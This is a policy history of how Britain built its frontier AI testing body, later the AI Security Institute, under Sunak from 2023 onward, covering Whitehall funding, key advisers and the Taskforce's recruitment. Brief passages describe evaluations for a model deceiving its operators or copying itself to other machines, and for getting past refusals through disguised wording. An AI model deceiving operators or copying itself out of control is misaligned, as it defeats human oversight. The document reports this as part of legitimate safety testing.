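# Sunak, catastrophic risk and the building of Britain's frontier AI testing body, 2023 to 2026

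## What a government needs to test frontier AI, and the rival explanations of who builds it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their developers release them. It began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and took its present name in February 2025. No other state had a well-funded team of this kind when Britain started.

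Britain was not the obvious country to build a frontier AI testing body first. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their history of British AI regulation, that it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. But in 2023 it had a prime minister with a personal interest in the subject, a burst of public talk about catastrophe, and a long-established pool of talent. Explanations differ over which of these led Britain to build the body.

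### Frontier AI, and why a state would test it

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called model weights, which its developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Developers do not write the model's abilities in by hand, so even they do not have a full list of them when training ends. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The declaration that governments signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 applies the term to models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and to some narrow systems, built for one task, that could do serious harm (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

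What counts as frontier AI changes as models improve, so a government has to keep renewing its ability to test it. A task that was difficult for the best model of 2023 may be trivial for the best model of 2026.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or be made to do. To test whether a model could help an amateur break into a computer network, for example, testers write a series of tasks that a real attacker would have to complete, give the model an attacker's tools, and run it many times on each task. They vary the wording, since a model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a disguised one. Then they score the attempts, often against the performance of human experts. A successful break-in shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because more skilled testers might have got better results.

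The British government made its case for testing frontier AI itself in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding policy paper, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The paper named four areas for early tests: a model's ability to help with crime and weapons, harm to society such as manipulation or bias, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, which covers abilities like deceiving operators or copying itself to other machines. Companies did most of this testing themselves, without a common standard, and neither governments nor anyone else outside could check the results. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer reassuring results.

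The need for classified knowledge is the better argument for government testing, because private auditors cannot meet it. To judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a tester has to know what real help would look like, and that knowledge is largely classified. DSIT argued that only governments can run such tests. Independent auditors, or a regulator with power to demand evidence, could in principle address the other complaints about company testing.

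Britain built a testing body without regulatory powers. The institute would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for release decisions, and DSIT specified that an evaluation was not a pass/fail test. Araujo and colleagues found that the American and Japanese institutes that followed also lacked regulatory powers, while the European Union's AI Office both regulates and evaluates. They also report the criticism that testers who depend on companies' goodwill may lose their impartiality. The concern is fair, since the British institute's design makes it dependent on that goodwill.

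### Five measures of capacity

Evaluation capacity is a government's own ability to test frontier AI. Its five measures are technical staff, money, computing power, access to models, and completed tests.

Skilled staff matter most, because weak testers can make a model look safer than it is. DSIT's paper calls this danger the "evaluation-capability gap", where a model can do more than its evaluators manage to show. By late 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) counted more than 100 technical staff, and its senior people included veterans of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies whose models it tests. Such people could earn far more elsewhere, and money is needed mostly to hire them. AISI's budget is £66 million a year. Computing power comes next, since testers have to run a model many times, and research on safeguards can mean training one. AISI doesn't have its own machine for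 this, but it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of shared public computing.

Access is different because a government cannot simply buy it. The companies hold the weights, and in 2023 no British law required them to give government testers access. There are also levels of access. Any paying customer can test a model after release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, gives the company time to fix what the testers find. Testers might also ask for a version with the safeguards switched off, or for the weights themselves, and each step requires more trust.

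Completed tests are the output of all this, and the hardest thing to fake. Their number is still an imperfect measure, because a week of shallow probing and three months of serious work each count as one test, and a government may keep the most alarming results secret.

A government can announce an AI safety institute quickly, but the announcement does not give it the means to test frontier AI. Several governments had announced one by October 2024, and Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an AI safety institute. Canada had promised C$50 million but had given no public update on its work. Singapore had redesignated an existing centre. Funding was unclear for Japan and France. The American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff.

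Accounts of Britain's funding differ. Araujo and colleagues list it as £100 million until 2030, though at £66 million a year that would last about eighteen months. DSIT's founding paper describes an initial £100 million investment in the taskforce, then annual funding at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

### Who controls what in Whitehall

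The three offices that matter here are No 10 (the prime minister's office in Downing Street), the Treasury (the finance ministry) and DSIT (the ministry that houses AISI). Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, two months before the taskforce.

He could do that because a British prime minister can reorganise government almost freely. According to *Machinery of government changes*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the prime minister needs no prior approval from Parliament to create or abolish ministerial roles. The legal order that usually follows takes effect unless MPs object. The Institute notes that in the United States, by contrast, the Senate has to confirm cabinet appointments.

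Getting money is slower, though Parliament is not usually the obstacle. The House of Commons votes on each department's spending every year, but only the government can propose it. MPs can propose cutting a sum but not raising it, and under the procedure in HM Treasury's *Supply Estimates* (2026), the bill that follows passes without further debate. A government with a Commons majority does not ordinarily lose these votes. Once the Commons has approved the money, a department can move it between activities under the same spending limit.

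The Treasury has the main control over spending. It sets departments' budgets over several years, but departments also need its consent to spend the money. HM Treasury's *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) requires this consent for all spending. Departments hold it in advance for routine items and must seek it afresh for anything novel or contentious. The Treasury treats even the announcement of a new policy as a possible commitment, so a minister is supposed to have consent before making the speech. A spending proposal goes no further if Treasury ministers are unhappy with it. DSIT employs the staff and answers for the money, while the Treasury can refuse spending and No 10 can put pressure on both.

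There is some disagreement about how much pressure No 10 can apply. Thomas (2021), in *The heart of the problem*, describes a highly centralised state with a weak centre, in which the prime minister's own team is underpowered beside the Treasury. This weakness seems to count against the idea of an all-powerful sponsor, but it may partly explain why sponsorship matters. If No 10 lacks the staff to drive forty projects, the two or three that a prime minister personally pushes will have a large advantage over the rest.

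Treasury rules normally require an act of Parliament before a department starts a significant new service that is meant to last, or sets up a new public body. The exemptions for small projects cover schemes of up to two years or £2.75 million a year, and a £100 million unit meant to be permanent fits neither. But AISI is part of DSIT, not a separate public body. Its legal cover is most likely the department's ordinary authority to employ people and its existing powers to fund research, so no bill was necessary. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, records that the prime minister announced the institute on 26 October and that a policy paper followed on 2 November.

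Donelan defended setting up the institute by policy paper instead of by law because it was faster. She told a parliamentary committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that legislation takes about a year on average and that new models were due within six months. But when one minister sets up a body by policy paper, another can rename, shrink or close it the same way. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a 2025 opinion piece in PoliticsHome, still called for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing.

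### How an idea gets its moment

So a prime minister could do this quickly. The standard tool for thinking about why one would want to comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he used interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport to examine why some subjects suddenly get serious attention while others wait for decades.

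Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials notice problems through statistics, disasters or complaints. Specialists write, exchange and revise proposals for years, whether or not anybody in power is listening. Politics includes elections, public mood and changes of leader. Occasionally the three line up and a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. A policy entrepreneur is somebody who has put time, reputation or money into a proposal and waits for a window, then uses it to join the proposal to a problem and a willing politician.

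Urban public transport shows how advocates can attach the same solution to one problem after another. Its advocates in Washington first proposed federal money for buses and trains as a way to reduce traffic jams. When pollution became the main concern, they proposed much the same programme to clean the air, and after the oil shortages of the 1970s they proposed it to save fuel. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* concludes that advocates should develop a solution first and then look for problems it could address.

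The model has limits. Kingdon was describing Washington, where a proposal needs years of softening-up before enough people will accept it. The Power to Persuade essay suggests that entrepreneurs have more room in smaller systems, and can skip some of the softening-up by importing an idea that already has a reputation elsewhere. An idea can also reach the agenda without being adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reserves "adoption" for the point where a government formally picks one idea over its competitors. The model is also too easy to apply, because anyone looking back at a policy that happened can find a problem, a proposal and some politics. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Policy & Politics, 2018) criticises most scholars who use the model for never connecting it to a coherent programme of research.

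It is better, then, as a way of sorting causes than as a cause.

### Three explanations

The leadership explanation emphasises politics in Kingdon's sense, and one person in particular. A prime minister or president decides that testing frontier AI matters and commits authority, time and money to it. On this account, the leader has to press the Treasury, make appointments and protect the result, because attention without this political sponsorship is not enough. As prime minister, Boris Johnson warned the United Nations in 2019 about "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy immediately came of it.

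The salience explanation attributes the government's response mainly to how prominent, or salient, catastrophic risk from AI had become. Catastrophic risk means harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, up to human extinction. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people who had ignored AI began to worry about it. On this view, almost any competent government would have reacted, and the leader who happened to be in office gets too much of the credit.

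The structural explanation is based on conditions that change slowly. Britain had strong universities and intelligence agencies, the constitution described above, and DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. These conditions make it possible to staff a testing body and get companies to talk to it, whoever is in charge.

| If this matters most | Timing | Differences between countries | When the leader leaves |
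|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A body appears soon after a leader takes up the subject | Similar countries diverge because their leaders do | It loses money, status or purpose unless the successor adopts it |
| Salience of catastrophic risk | Bodies follow shocks and alarming news, under any leader | Countries with the same news act at about the same time; the more worried build more | Little changes while the fear lasts; support drains away when it fades |
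| Structural factors | Capacity grows gradually, with no special reason for 2023 | Countries with the most talent, companies and security expertise lead, the United States above all | The body carries on much as before |

Unlike the others, the last column is about why a body lasted, and a cause that was decisive in founding it may be irrelevant to its survival. Theresa May created three departments in 2016 to show what her government cared about, and later prime ministers have abolished or restructured all of them, according to the Institute for Government. The Department for Work and Pensions, which dates from 2001 and had a large practical job to do, has largely escaped such changes. Units inside No 10 are even less secure. They "come and go capriciously", according to the Institute's *The challenges of the coming decades can only be tackled with a smarter centre*. A founder's enthusiasm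 is therefore a poor guarantee of survival. A testing body that outlasts its founder's time in office probably has other support, such as a new sponsor, a settled budget, or results that other parts of government rely on.

The explanations also overlap. A leader may act because he is frightened, in which case fear is the cause and leadership is the means by which it affects policy. Britain's constitution is a structural factor, but its effect is to give the leader's wishes more weight. Salience is especially hard to isolate, because a prime minister who gives speeches about extinction raises it himself, and citing the resulting headlines as the reason he acted would be circular. The useful evidence comes from cases where one factor changes and the others stay mostly the same, such as one country under a new leader, or two countries that had the same news coverage but responded differently.

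## January to June 2023: how catastrophic risk reached Sunak and changed the Taskforce's purpose

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was more comfortable with the technology industry than most British politicians. He had an MBA from Stanford and had spent fourteen years in finance, partly as a technology investor, according to *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' outside jobs. But his first interest in AI as prime minister was economic. Productivity growth was weak and business investment had stalled. Ritchie and colleagues describe a government looking hard for sources of growth, with technology high on its list.

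### Policy before the alarm

In March 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) to Parliament as a white paper, a formal statement of policy. Existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress. The government planned no new law at first, because Donelan thought that legislating too early would burden businesses. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government also thought it too early for specific regulation of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

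The white paper mentions catastrophic risk in a box about fifty pages in. Officials planned a central team to track risks that no single regulator covered. Its risk register would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as AI-related biological threats and existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Officials also warned that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk. In CSER's *Response AI Regulation White Paper*, a researcher linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government. AI catastrophe was therefore already in official policy by March, but only as an entry on a planned risk register.

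Ministers had mentioned a taskforce in March, in an update to Britain's foreign and defence policy, and on 24 April Sunak and Donelan gave it £100 million. According to the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would "ensure sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". It would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Much of the press release was about faster medical diagnoses, teachers' workloads, and research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth.

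The Taskforce's organisation was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Like that unit, it would bring in outside experts and have an outside chair. It would report directly to Sunak and Donelan.

Safety was also one of the Taskforce's purposes in April. Donelan said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems, and that the Taskforce would prioritise this. But her reason was that the public and businesses would adopt only technology they trusted. The announcement did not mention extinction or weapons, or propose that the state test companies' models before release.

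This was exactly a month before Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies in Downing Street, so the meeting cannot have prompted the £100 million. The Taskforce began as part of Sunak's growth policy.

### The spring warnings

The April announcement did follow one very public warning. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any AI model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's latest. More than a thousand researchers and technologists signed, among them Elon Musk. Ritchie and colleagues name several British signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technology investor Ian Hogarth.

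Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, soon cited the letter in a Commons debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation".

Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through the European Parliament, later dated Britain's awakening to this letter. Until then, he said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), everyone in Britain from Parliament to the executive had been "asleep at the wheel". The date may be right for Parliament. It is harder to accept for Sunak, whose government announced the £100 million a month after the letter and still presented it mostly as an investment in growth. (Spending announcements take weeks to prepare, so the letter may simply have arrived too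 late to change this one.)

On 13 April the *Financial Times* published an essay by Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups. He warned that "God-like AI" could escape human control or understanding and lead to "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises his remedies: more research on keeping AI under control, cooperation between the companies instead of a race, and some government oversight. A reader who shared the essay on the forum LessWrong, in a post headed *Financial Times* (2023), said it had apparently been the most-read story on the newspaper's site.

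Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born scientist whose work underlies most modern AI, then resigned from Google to speak freely, and said he had some regrets about his life's work. STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him telling a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not", and he was not sure there was a solution.

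ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, so many people had a reason to be curious about AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, told the government in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* that concern about risks to society as a whole had grown since March. The signatures, the speeches in Parliament and the readership of Hogarth's essay also show that technologists, politicians and readers of a financial newspaper were paying attention. None of this shows how many voters worried about extinction, or whether they would have ranked it anywhere near inflation.

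Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were among the executives who met Vice President Kamala Harris and the US national security adviser on 4 May (White House, 2023), almost three weeks before they saw Sunak. Meeting them therefore can't by itself explain what Britain did next.

### The meeting of 24 May

Altman and Amodei came to Downing Street on 24 May with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the three executives' joint statement with Sunak, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", along with voluntary safety measures and international cooperation. The executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. The statement does not record who brought up existential threats, and it mentions neither a summit nor early access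 to models.

Two later accounts disagree about who did. Sunak gave his in 2026 to Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, in "AI's Mythos Moment", an episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*. He said the three men told him that the technology was improving so fast that it surprised even them, and that it would bring new risks during his time in office. He thought about the conversation overnight and told his team the next day that they had to do something. He had in mind a dedicated meeting of world leaders that would include the companies, because they, not governments, were building the technology.

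TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports instead that it was Sunak who raised the risks, surprising his visitors after polite talk about economic opportunities. By this account, he asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit in November, and got each of them to agree to let the government test models before release.

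The declaration TIME describes matches the extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, but that statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. TIME's sources may have confused two events. But collecting hundreds of signatures takes time, so the executives may have already signed and Sunak may have known about it. If he knew, somebody close to him was well informed about the AI safety world before the meeting.

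Sunak's account also has weaknesses. He was speaking three years later and dated the start of the summit planning only to "early '23". He is also now an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic, and his account makes the company heads look responsible and public-spirited. ACOBA found nothing to suggest that he had acted in office in the hope of a job with Anthropic, though it accepted that some of his policies could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. He told ACOBA that his Anthropic fees would go to a charity he had set up with his wife. TIME's two sources are anonymous and may have had reasons to make Sunak look far-sighted.

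TIME's version fits the surrounding dates better on the main point. Sunak had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan the week before, and the joint statement refers to an agreement there that AI safety would increasingly be an international effort. He therefore already knew that AI carried risks when he met the three visitors. They may still have persuaded him that the risks were closer than he had thought, which would make both accounts partly true.

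The origin of the summit is even less certain. Sunak remembered that the idea came to him the day after the meeting, but TIME reports that he issued invitations during it. Ritchie and colleagues report that the executives argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. They also note that a House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London in 2018, though on the ethical use of AI.

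If the executives raised the danger, they were acting as policy entrepreneurs. If Sunak raised it, his advisers had probably already played that role. In both accounts, Sunak himself decided to act, and he was not responding to pressure from voters.

Growth remained on the agenda. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and they discussed expanding the industry and making Britain a science and technology superpower, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023).

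### June: the same money with a new purpose

The extinction statement of 30 May said in a single sentence that the world should give the danger of AI wiping out humanity the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News, he told broadcasters that people would be concerned by such reports and that he wanted to reassure them. His post and remarks accounted for some of the attention the warning received in Britain.

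Policy had not visibly changed yet. The next day, Hayward (2023) described the government as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*.

On 7 June, as Sunak arrived in Washington to see President Biden, his office announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' warning of the week before and the Downing Street meeting. Sunak later recalled some nervousness among officials about having six months to arrange a world summit on a subject that had never had one.

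On 12 June Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his speech (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023), he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share. TIME reports that Sunak's own staff were trying to work out what the phrase meant. Settling the question took many months of negotiation.

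In the same speech Sunak changed what the £100 million was for. His government's descriptions of the Taskforce over eight weeks show how the emphasis moved:

| Date in 2023 | How the government described the Taskforce or its money |
|---|---|
| 24 April | National capability and "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" |
| 24 May | Better public services, plus approaches to AI safety that would inform other countries |
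| 7 June | Helping to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI" |
| 12 June | "More funding to AI safety than any other government" |
| 18 June | Leading "vital AI safety research", while also seizing AI's opportunities |

The sum stayed the same throughout. Sunak already had a funded unit that reported to him and did not yet have a permanent chair, so he did not need a new budget or organisation. The Taskforce was a ready-made solution, like the buses and trains in Kingdon's example, and by June there was a new problem to attach it to.

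The change was limited, since safety was already there in April and growth was still there in June. Sunak told the Tech Week audience that his goal was to make Britain the best country in the world for technology, and he presented leading on safety as part of that. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reports his answer when someone asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He talked first about jobs and misuse, then about models having abilities that their creators had not foreseen, which he said led to risks "that some would call existential". He did not sound convinced that catastrophe was imminent, but he seems to have thought the possibility serious enough to spend money on, and to have seen an advantage for Britain in going first.

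The new purpose did not bring new law either. Stephenson Harwood's *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, interpreted the speech as a further move away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. That prediction proved wrong for the rest of Sunak's time in office. By October he was saying that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In June the government had changed the job of one small unit and kept the white paper's approach to regulation.

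Hogarth's appointment as chair on 18 June made the Taskforce's new purpose clear. It came nine weeks after his essay and about three months after he signed the letter calling for a pause. He had other obvious qualifications, having founded the concert-listing company Songkick and a venture capital fund, and co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. But a government that still saw the Taskforce mainly as a way to get AI into hospitals and schools would probably not have chosen him. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research before the summit as a key focus. Hogarth was blunter, writing "We have £100m to spend on AI safety" in his public call for recruits, which a reader copied to the Effective Altruism Forum as *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*.

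These dates can't fully separate the effect of Sunak's leadership from that of the issue's salience, because Hinton's resignation, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement all fell within about a month. Salience explains why the subject came up when it did. It explains less well why the government responded with a public testing body, when the pause letter had called for a halt to training and critics in Parliament wanted regulation. That choice depended on what Sunak was willing to do and on his advisers.

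### Who carried the idea into government

Matt Clifford's role is the best documented. He was an entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the government's funder of high-risk science. The April press release named him as adviser to Sunak and Donelan on setting up the Taskforce. According to a TIME profile, he helped design it that spring and was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies. Clifford argued that governments have established ways of talking to each other about dangerous technologies, but had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic until 2023.

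TIME describes the body Clifford helped design as one meant to lead safety research, but ministers did not describe it that way in April. The public record does not show whether Clifford had safety in mind from the start and let the growth case persuade his colleagues, or whether TIME attributed the body's later purpose to its original design.

Henry de Zoete worked closer to Sunak, as the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Oxford Martin School, where he later became a fellow, says in its profile *Henry de Zoete* that he led Britain's approach to AI, including the Bletchley Park summit and the creation of the AI Safety Institute. He had been a special adviser in the education department a decade earlier and had sat on the Cabinet Office board since 2020, so he knew how to get things through Whitehall. His documented achievements come after May, so there is stronger evidence that he helped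 turn Sunak's interest into an institution than that he created the interest.

The Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank, proposed a more ambitious version of the plan. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) called for a national laboratory named Sentinel to research and test safe AI, which would become the "brain" of a British and eventually an international regulator. William Hague is a former Conservative leader, so the proposal had backing from both main parties. They also wanted the Taskforce to answer to the prime minister alone and thought £100 million was too little.

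Blair and Hague's report came out on 13 June, the day after Sunak's speech, so it cannot have inspired the Taskforce or the first announcement of its new purpose, although they had published an earlier paper in February on science and technology in general. The June report is more useful as evidence of how people around government were thinking. It complained that official advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, and that even the latest strategy of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, had little or nothing about these models. Blair and Hague wrote that most real expertise was now inside the companies. If that was right, a prime minister who wanted good advice had to get it from people with ties to the industry.

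Concern about catastrophic risk also reached Sunak's government through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members rank human extinction, including extinction caused by AI, among the most important problems, and its supporters had been funding and writing about AI risk for years before ChatGPT. So when the government wanted people who had already thought about catastrophic AI, many of the candidates had some connection to the movement. The person who posted Hogarth's call on the movement's forum had no link to the Taskforce, but noted approvingly that the new chair seemed to take existential risk seriously.

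### The charge that industry and a narrow network set the agenda

Critics saw these connections as signs of a closed group. Byline Times (2023) wrote that effective altruism's "fingerprints and funding" were all over frontier AI and the research on its risks, and asked whether the public could trust the people in the Taskforce. It drew on work by The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates technology and democracy. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) reported that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017. Clifford was on sabbatical from the company while he worked for Sunak.

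Hassabis ran one of the three companies, advised the government on AI, was an investor in Clifford's business, met Sunak on 24 May and appeared beside him at London Tech Week. The government's summit announcement quoted five supporters from outside government, all of them company executives. One was Marc Warner of the British AI firm Faculty, which OpenAI had just appointed as its technical partner.

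Critics also argued more broadly that talk of catastrophe suited the companies. ITPro Today reported in October that many researchers and civil society leaders saw Sunak's position as a way to court technology firms while the economy was weak. On this view, attention to hypothetical superintelligence distracted politicians from laws against existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, said AI was "already causing problems in the present" and needed democratic regulation and independent oversight.

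Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, replied that Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid repeating work under way elsewhere, for example in the G7. That is a reasonable defence of the summit's agenda, but it does not explain why Britain had no new law on the more ordinary harms. Hassabis said that nobody should wait until the eve of artificial general intelligence to discuss its risks, and that the long-term danger mattered as much as bias and disinformation. He may well be right, but that does not answer the complaint that companies like his had too much of Sunak's time.

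The dates count against the strongest form of the charge, that the executives frightened Sunak to get light regulation. Ministers had already decided against early legislation by March, before the Downing Street meeting and before anyone in government was talking much about extinction. That spring the executives also made a new commitment, though a vague and voluntary one, to let the state look at their models. Many people with no stake in the companies, by then including Hinton, were giving the same warning.

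The milder charge is better supported. A small group of people who knew each other, several of them with money or careers in the industry, had a large say in which dangers the government would spend £100 million on. The government changed the Taskforce's purpose without a public consultation or a vote in Parliament. It did deal with the most obvious financial conflict. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, with regular checks as the Taskforce's work developed. Selling the shares could not change his outlook, which was part of the reason Sunak had picked him.

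## June to October 2023: recruiting outsiders and building the team

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023, he had £100 million to spend and less than five months until Sunak's summit on 1 and 2 November. DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, figures Hogarth gave that September in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023). The researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April after Michelle Donelan recruited him.

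### What the Vaccine Taskforce model meant in practice

Ministers wanted the new unit to work like the Vaccine Taskforce. When the UK government announced Hogarth's appointment, it promised him "the same agility and delegated authority". Delegated authority lets someone make decisions without asking more senior people, normally up to a limit of money or rank. The announcement gave no limit and did not list the decisions Hogarth could make alone.

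The usual process is slow. Tom Westgarth, who spent a year on AI policy in DSIT under the next government, writes in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country* that to fund anything above roughly £5 million he needed the agreement of up to nine people or bodies, from his own director to the Treasury and No 10. Finance, personnel, legal and commercial teams also approved projects one after another, and each could delay them. Westgarth thinks the Vaccine Taskforce did better because it brought finance, personnel and legal staff into the same forum, where they could settle a question together and somebody was accountable for the answer.

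Hogarth's Taskforce got less freedom than the June announcement implied. He called it a start-up inside government, but he also wrote in his September report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's permanent secretary, its most senior official, still answered to Parliament for the money. The Treasury controlled the Taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's. The Taskforce may have had quicker informal arrangements, but Hogarth did not claim any formal exemption.

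Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, which gave him direct access to people who could settle arguments. The head of a unit inside a ministry would ordinarily report to a director general, who reports to the permanent secretary. A reporting line to the prime minister can still be a formality if the prime minister never has time to meet.

Ollie Ilott's move to the Taskforce is better evidence of Sunak's commitment than praise in a speech, because giving up a senior official from his own office makes a prime minister's daily work harder. Ilott had run the domestic side of the prime minister's private office, the small group of officials who handle his papers and tell departments what he wants. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, and teams working on the Brexit negotiations. He became the Taskforce's director,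 in charge of its civil servants. Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing him and compared Ilott's energy to that of General Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project.

Ilott also knew how Whitehall worked, unlike Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service". Westgarth writes that one WhatsApp message from the right adviser to the right minister can achieve more than six months of formal process, although he warns that going around colleagues annoys them. Ilott had just left the prime minister's private office, so he presumably knew whom to contact.

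The data science team at No 10 also worked with the Taskforce to provide computing infrastructure. Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety, was a career official who had worked in the joint No 10 and Cabinet Office COVID-19 unit and on housing Ukrainian refugees, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The Taskforce worked from the same Westminster building as the Treasury.

A prime minister's support does not always have this effect. Westgarth recalls ministers asking other teams and agencies how they would help deliver the next government's AI plan, which had fifty recommendations. One agency answered each recommendation by saying, in effect, that it would carry on with what it was already doing. He suggests that priorities and ministers change so often that officials may see little point in rearranging their work. He found public deadlines more useful, because Whitehall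 becomes desperate for something to announce. The summit gave the Taskforce such a deadline, and Hogarth's September report mentions several times how close it was. Sunak's backing would probably have achieved less without a date by which he had to show the world results.

### Hiring, pay, security and procurement

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions. The Civil Service Commission (2024), which enforces this requirement, reports that departments appointed 98,328 people in 2023/24, only 6,977 of them (about 7%) by exception. The number of exceptions had fallen by a quarter since the year before.

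The pandemic was very different. Departments made 30,181 appointments by exception in 2020–21, almost six times as many as in the previous year, as reported by Dunton (2021), in *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in ‘exceptional’ appointments*. So the hiring rules were much looser in practice when the Vaccine Taskforce was at work than when Hogarth was recruiting. (A few dozen AI researchers would hardly show up in national totals, so these figures can't rule out special treatment for the Taskforce.)

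Sunak did not need to change the law to let Hogarth recruit specialists. Exceptions already existed for temporary appointments and for secondments, in which somebody works for the government temporarily and then returns to their employer. According to a Civil Service Commission review (2024), departments could make many of these appointments on their own authority. They needed the Commission's advance approval only for people at or above the second tier of the senior civil service, or for anyone paid at that level. The Commission found two minor breaches at DSIT in 2023/24, in which recruiters had failed to assess candidates on qualities listed in the job advertisement.

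The Taskforce used part-timers and borrowed staff. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to design tests for social harms, and Hogarth's research director kept his university post. Such arrangements are quick to set up because people don't have to give up their careers to join a unit that might not last a year. Hogarth also collected expressions of interest through an online form and advertised some engineering jobs.

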